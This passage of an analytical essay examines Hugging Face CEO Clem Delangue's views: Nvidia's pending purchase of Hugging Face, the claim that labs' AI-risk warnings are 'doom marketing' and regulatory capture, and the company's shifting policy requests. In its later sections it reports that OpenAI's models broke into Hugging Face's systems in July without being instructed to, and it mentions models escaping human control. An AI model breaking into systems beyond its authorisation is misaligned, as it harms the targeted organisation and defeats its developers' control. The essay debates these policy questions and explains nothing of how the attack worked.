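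Nvidia's interest in dispersing power does not extend to chips, though. Ten civil society organisations have asked European competition authorities to investigate the purchase, warning that Europe could exchange dependence on a few companies' models for dependence on Nvidia's hardware (Bologa, 2026, *AI Antitrust*). Nvidia also has a financial stake in closed models. Its finance chief, Colette Kress, said in August that it had invested nearly $50 billion in labs developing advanced models (Fortune, 2026).

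Nvidia could keep every one of Huang's promises and still favor its own products on the platform. It could make its own chips the default choice, support new models on them first, or display its own models most prominently. It already publishes more open models and data on the Hub than anyone else. w.media's *NVIDIA set to acquire AI town square Hugging Face* quotes Vivek Arya, a Bank of America analyst, as saying that the deal would give Nvidia "control of the town square" and an early view of where AI is going. Even Zeus Kerravala, an industry analyst who is positive about the deal, advises companies to design their systems so that they can move to other chips.

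The promises also depend on who runs Nvidia. When Huang resigned in November, Lambert expected much of the company's funding for open models to dry up. Delangue called the resignation a sad day and promised to fight harder than ever for open source AI, according to IT168's *英伟达最新表态* (2026), a Chinese report on Nvidia's next earnings call. On that call Kress, by then interim chief executive, reaffirmed the plans for Hugging Face. Nvidia's board reinstated Huang on 23 November, according to NPR's *Trump claims credit as Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia* (2026). The brief alarm showed how much of the open ecosystem's funding people thought depended on him.

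EconoTimes reported on 4 December that Nvidia's deal to buy Hugging Face was still pending. The US Justice Department is asking whether the deal would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and use Hugging Face to hurt rivals, according to a Reuters report described in Stan (2026), *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*. By the end of October, the department had announced neither a challenge nor the second request that opens an in-depth review, according to 方 (2026), *輝達百億美元併購Hugging Face 美國司法部審查影響AI競爭*.

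European regulators are looking at the neutrality pledge too, but they may lack the power to review the purchase. Bologa explains that EU merger rules normally apply only if at least two of the companies each have more than €250 million in EU turnover. Hugging Face's worldwide revenue is about $150 million. Nvidia is already contesting the EU's review of its earlier purchase of the Israeli startup Run:ai, which also fell short of the threshold, and a court is due to rule in December.

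Openness gives users some protection if Nvidia breaks its word. They can keep the weights they have downloaded, and where the licence allows it, another site can host copies. Alibaba already runs a rival hub, ModelScope. Moving 18 million users and the software that automatically fetches models from the Hub would be much harder. Publishing weights makes individual models hard to monopolise, but the Hub where people find them still became valuable enough for Nvidia to want to own it.

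## AI doom, regulatory capture and the company's changing demands

Delangue's worry about who controls AI also affects how he interprets warnings that AI itself is dangerous. Premise 5 combines four claims: labs exaggerate the danger, the exaggeration sells their products, it leads to rules that favour established firms, and the public should therefore discount the warnings. Delangue has stated some of them much more plainly than others.

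### What Delangue has said

Hugging Face's CEO is clearest about marketing. In June 2026 he suggested in a post that having a model designated too dangerous helps its maker's sales pitch, and Bloomberg invited him to explain. In *Hugging Face CEO Weighs In on Anthropic AI Model's 'Dangerous' Label*, he said the labs had been doing "doom marketing for quite many years" and gave GPT-2 as his example. But he also repeated, apparently with approval, the view that it isn't completely unfair to regulate companies that advertise this way.

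There seems to be no early first-hand record of Delangue using the phrase "regulatory capture", which means that rules end up serving the firms lawmakers wanted to restrain. The closest is an undated POLITICO Tech podcast, *The Hugging Face case for open AI*, recorded while Washington was considering new regulations. In it, he argued that open-source AI is necessary to prevent big technology companies from gaining more market power.

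Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, was more direct, heading a section of his written statement to the US Senate "Regulatory Capture by Large Tech Corporations". He also exaggerated, as people who warn of AI's dangers sometimes do, by telling the senators that the AI industry had solved the problem of explaining its models' reasoning, which it hadn't.

On 5 November 2026, at a WIRED event in Miami, Delangue said the chance of AI causing human extinction was close to zero, according to Sina's *Hugging Face CEO：AI“末日风险”接近于零，真正危险来自闭门造车* (2026). He said the main risk came from a few companies developing frontier models behind closed doors. Jornal 24 Horas' *O risco da IA para a humanidade é ‘próximo de zero’* (2026) adds his remark that many other things could destroy the world. He doesn't cite the labs' motives as the reason for his estimate in either account,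 so the claim that the public should discount the labs' warnings is partly a reconstruction.

### Exaggeration and sales

GPT-2 is a weaker example of doom as marketing than it looks. OpenAI announced the model in February 2019 but at first published only a small version, because it feared that people would use the full one for fake news, impersonation and spam, which are harms far short of doom. It released the full version that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. OpenAI also had no model to sell until it opened its first commercial API in June 2020. The publicity may have helped attract investors (Microsoft put in $1 billion in July 2019), which would be a kind of marketing.

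Claude Mythos Preview, one of the models Bloomberg asked Delangue about, is a better test. In April 2026 Anthropic gave the model only to selected organisations, to use in securing their software, because it said the model's hacking ability had leapt. Epoch AI (2026) reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* and found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of trend. It was unclear how much better the model was at finding flaws in practice.

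So Anthropic's warning was at least partly accurate. It was probably also good advertising, since a customer who hears that a model is dangerously good at hacking will assume it is good at programming. Anthropic gave up some sales by restricting access, though in June it launched a model of the same class for general use, with safeguards.

Delangue has more reason than most to take warnings about hacking seriously, since OpenAI's models broke into his company in July. He can consistently hold that AI hacking is a real danger and that extinction isn't. But the phrase "doom marketing" blurs that distinction, because Anthropic had restricted Mythos over the risk of hacking.

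### Who gains from the rules

The capture charge is based on the idea that a large lab could gain from a rule it also has to obey. Suppose a rule costs every developer $5 million a year in lawyers and testing. A lab with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.05% of it on compliance, while a startup with $10 million would spend half.

In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate committee that a new agency should license models above a certain level of capability. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), an essay on the website of the AI teaching group fast.ai, argued that similar proposals for standards on developing and deploying models would concentrate power.

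The labs' later actions fit the charge less well. In 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest models. *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Google added their names in July 2026 to the open letter urging the US government not to ban open weights. Anthropic didn't sign, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that he had never advocated a ban and wouldn't support one. He wanted the government to test every model above a certain capability level before release, whether open or closed.

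Even a rule that treats open and closed models alike could be harder on open ones. A company that hosts its model can submit it for testing with its filters in place, while anyone testing open weights has to assume that some users will remove the safeguards. Open models would therefore fail more often. Whether this amounts to regulatory capture depends on premise 4. If a model would do more harm than good once released, it should fail the test, even if Anthropic gains from the result.

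New York's RAISE Act comes close to what Delangue asked for in the Bloomberg interview. From 1 January 2027, frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Those duties don't apply to startups or universities, and wouldn't apply to Hugging Face at its present revenue. Legislators can evidently respond to fears about frontier AI without burdening small developers, although other states could set different thresholds.

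The federal government's treatment of Anthropic is harder to interpret. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to force the company to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An executive order that month had called only for a voluntary framework and disclaimed any licensing requirement. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) nonetheless describes the result as licensing in practice.

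This counts against the capture claim because a lab known for its warnings lost its best products for nearly three weeks, an outcome it would be unlikely to lobby for. But warnings can lead to a licensing system that nobody lobbied for, and Anthropic, with its money and lawyers, can survive three weeks off the market more easily than a startup can. Delangue gave his Bloomberg interview while the models were still unavailable. When the host asked whether the government had handled the matter correctly, he called its approach "not unfair overall".

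In September Amodei asked the leading developers to leave more time between major advances so they could evaluate new models properly. He cited the break-in at Hugging Face. Altman and Elon Musk agreed with him, and Altman promised to give independent evaluators "employee-like access" (Wheatley, 2026, *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down*).

An agreement among the largest labs deserves some suspicion. But if only those labs slow down, open developers get a chance to catch up. Perrigo estimates that they are three to six months behind. Evaluators with that much access would also provide some of the inspection that premise 1 requires, without anyone releasing weights.

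Open models face some restrictions that have little to do with fears of AI doom. Perrigo, citing Axios, notes that in July the Trump administration was considering a ban on leading Chinese models. A government can want such a ban because of its rivalry with China, whether or not it believes AI could cause human extinction.

### Discounting the warnings

Suppose Delangue is right about the marketing. If a lab would call its model dangerous whether or not it was, its announcement isn't evidence either way about whether the model is safe. We should go back to what we believed before we heard it and look for better evidence. An estimate close to zero therefore needs an argument other than suspicion of the labs.

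People with no frontier model to sell also give such warnings, including Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer who left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. In the same month as Delangue's estimate, Hinton said that superintelligence is closer than expected and that we don't know how to keep it under control (*'Sock puppets'*, Forbes Australia, 2026). Both men could be wrong, and Bengio has interests of his own because he founded a nonprofit that raises money for safety research. But neither profits when a customer chooses Claude over an open model.

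Delangue's estimate is low even compared with those of ordinary AI researchers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 of them in 2023. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment was 5%.

"Close to zero" is also vague. It could easily mean 0.1%, or it could mean one in a million. With about 8 billion people alive, a 0.1% risk comes to 8 million expected deaths, enough to justify a lot of spending on prevention. Without a number, we can't tell how far Delangue disagrees with the people he criticises.

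Hugging Face also has a commercial stake in this debate, and that stake is growing. Delangue said in Miami that the company now had more than 20 million developers. Anyone who discounts Amodei's alarm because he sells closed models should also discount Delangue's reassurance.

### Disagreement within Hugging Face

Wolf shares Delangue's general view of openness. In October 2024 he told a London audience that the benefits of open-source AI far outweigh its risks (Kahn, 2024, *Hugging Face cofounder Thomas Wolf says open-source AI’s benefits far outweigh its*). But his best-known criticism of the frontier labs concerns their promises. Amodei had predicted that AI could compress many decades of progress in biology into five to ten years. Wolf replied in his March 2025 essay *The Einstein AI Model* that he expected "yes-men on servers" instead.

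Wolf reasoned that developers train models to answer questions people can already answer, and that even the hardest benchmarks test this skill. A scientist like Einstein asks a question nobody else thought of, or doubts something everyone else believes. He said he had been an excellent student but then found he was a mediocre researcher, because the two require different skills. Models have since solved famous open problems in mathematics, so the essay looks dated as a forecast, although people had already posed those problems.

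If Wolf is right, the more extreme stories about AI taking over the world through its own inventions become less plausible, as do the more extreme sales pitches for AI. This offers limited reassurance about other dangers, because an AI agent can steal passwords by repeatedly trying known techniques.

A month before his essay, four of his colleagues at Hugging Face wrote about dangers of that more ordinary kind in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025). They ranked AI systems by how much control the user gives up. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. Higher up, the model chooses which tools to use and whether to continue, and at the highest level it writes and runs new code on its own.

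Mitchell and colleagues argued that the risks to people increase with each level of autonomy, and they worried most about safety, because safety failures can kill people. They cited a false alarm in 1980, when American computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way and people had to check other sources to confirm the error. An agent with full authority to act would have removed that check. They therefore wanted developers to stop short of full autonomy and keep people able to intervene.

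None of this requires superintelligence, and the paper doesn't predict extinction, so Delangue could accept it without changing his estimate. But asking all developers, open and closed, not to build a kind of system at all goes well beyond anything he has asked for. That request is also in tension with the company's own products. About a month earlier, Hugging Face had released smolagents, a free software library for building agents that act by writing code. Developers can choose whether to confine that code to a restricted environment.

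### What the company asked for, 2023 to 2026

In 2023 Delangue asked Congress for documentation and research funding. He also told TIME that Hugging Face could enforce community standards on the Hub that prevent harmful models from proliferating.

In March 2025 the company presented openness mainly as an American advantage. The Trump administration was collecting ideas for an AI Action Plan, and Hugging Face (2025) replied that the United States "must lead in open-source AI and open science". It asked for publicly funded computing for open projects, tax incentives for organisations that contribute to public datasets, and federal standards for measuring the energy efficiency of AI systems. It also warned that publishers' licensing deals with closed developers, worth hundreds of millions of dollars, could price small open developers out of good training data.

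The response cited a shaky estimate that open systems return 2,000 times the investment in them, so that $4 billion might generate $8 trillion in value. Such estimates come from research on open source software, which businesses had been building on for decades. It isn't clear that they apply to model weights, which a better release may replace within months.

The response treated safety mostly as security. It described AI systems as "first and foremost digital information systems", and so recommended that decades of cybersecurity practice guide their protection. It compared model cards to a software bill of materials, which lists a program's components. It didn't mention extinction or loss of control. Avijit Ghosh, one of the three employees who submitted it, had co-written the paper against fully autonomous agents a month earlier.

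By June 2026 Delangue was asking for lighter rules for open models than for frontier labs. He told Bloomberg that most open models are smaller and less dangerous, that anyone can test them easily, and that they come from many small organisations. His description fits the typical open model, but regulators worry about the most capable ones.

After the July intrusion, Hugging Face's CEO first asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing to build cyber defences and for the details of the attack, so that others could study them, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* (2026).

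In August he called for mandatory public reporting of attacks by AI agents. The New York Sun's *Head of Company Hit by Rogue AI Model Backs Consequences for Attacks* (2026) reported that he stopped short of supporting a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security throttle or shut down a model that had escaped human control. His caution is understandable given his business, because a government would have to restrict downloads for this power to work on open models too.

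Bolt (2026), in *Even After an AI Cyberattack, Hugging Face’s CEO Says We Doesn’t Need*, reports that he said in September that existing cyber laws were probably sufficient to govern AI. That is hard to reconcile with his other demands. Mandatory reporting would be a new legal duty. The main US hacking law punishes people who intentionally access a computer without permission, and a prosecutor might struggle to show intent because nobody at OpenAI told the models to break into Hugging Face.

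Delangue seemed to recognise the problem in November, when he said that autonomous cyberattacks must also be illegal so that somebody is responsible for them. Jornal 24 Horas reports that Hugging Face decided not to take legal action against OpenAI, so it won't test the existing law in court.

Throughout these years, the company wanted developers to disclose more and people outside the largest labs to be able to build their own AI. Model cards, bills of materials and incident reports all require a developer to write down things it might prefer to keep private. Delangue was also concerned about concentrated power from the start, though he gave it less space in 2023.

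Much of the rest may reflect the audience. Delangue (2023) testified at a hearing titled "Advancing Innovation Towards the National Interest". Two years later, Hugging Face's policy staff were writing to an administration that wanted American dominance in AI, so their talk of American leadership is weak evidence that anyone at the company had changed their mind.

Delangue's demand for mandatory incident reporting is the most likely to reflect a changed belief, since he began pressing for it after an attack unlike any his company had experienced. He came to rely more on defenders and less on the Hub's own standards, which may reflect another changed belief, though he was also answering different questions by then. His extinction estimate isn't evidence of a change in either direction, because there seems to be no earlier figure to compare it with.
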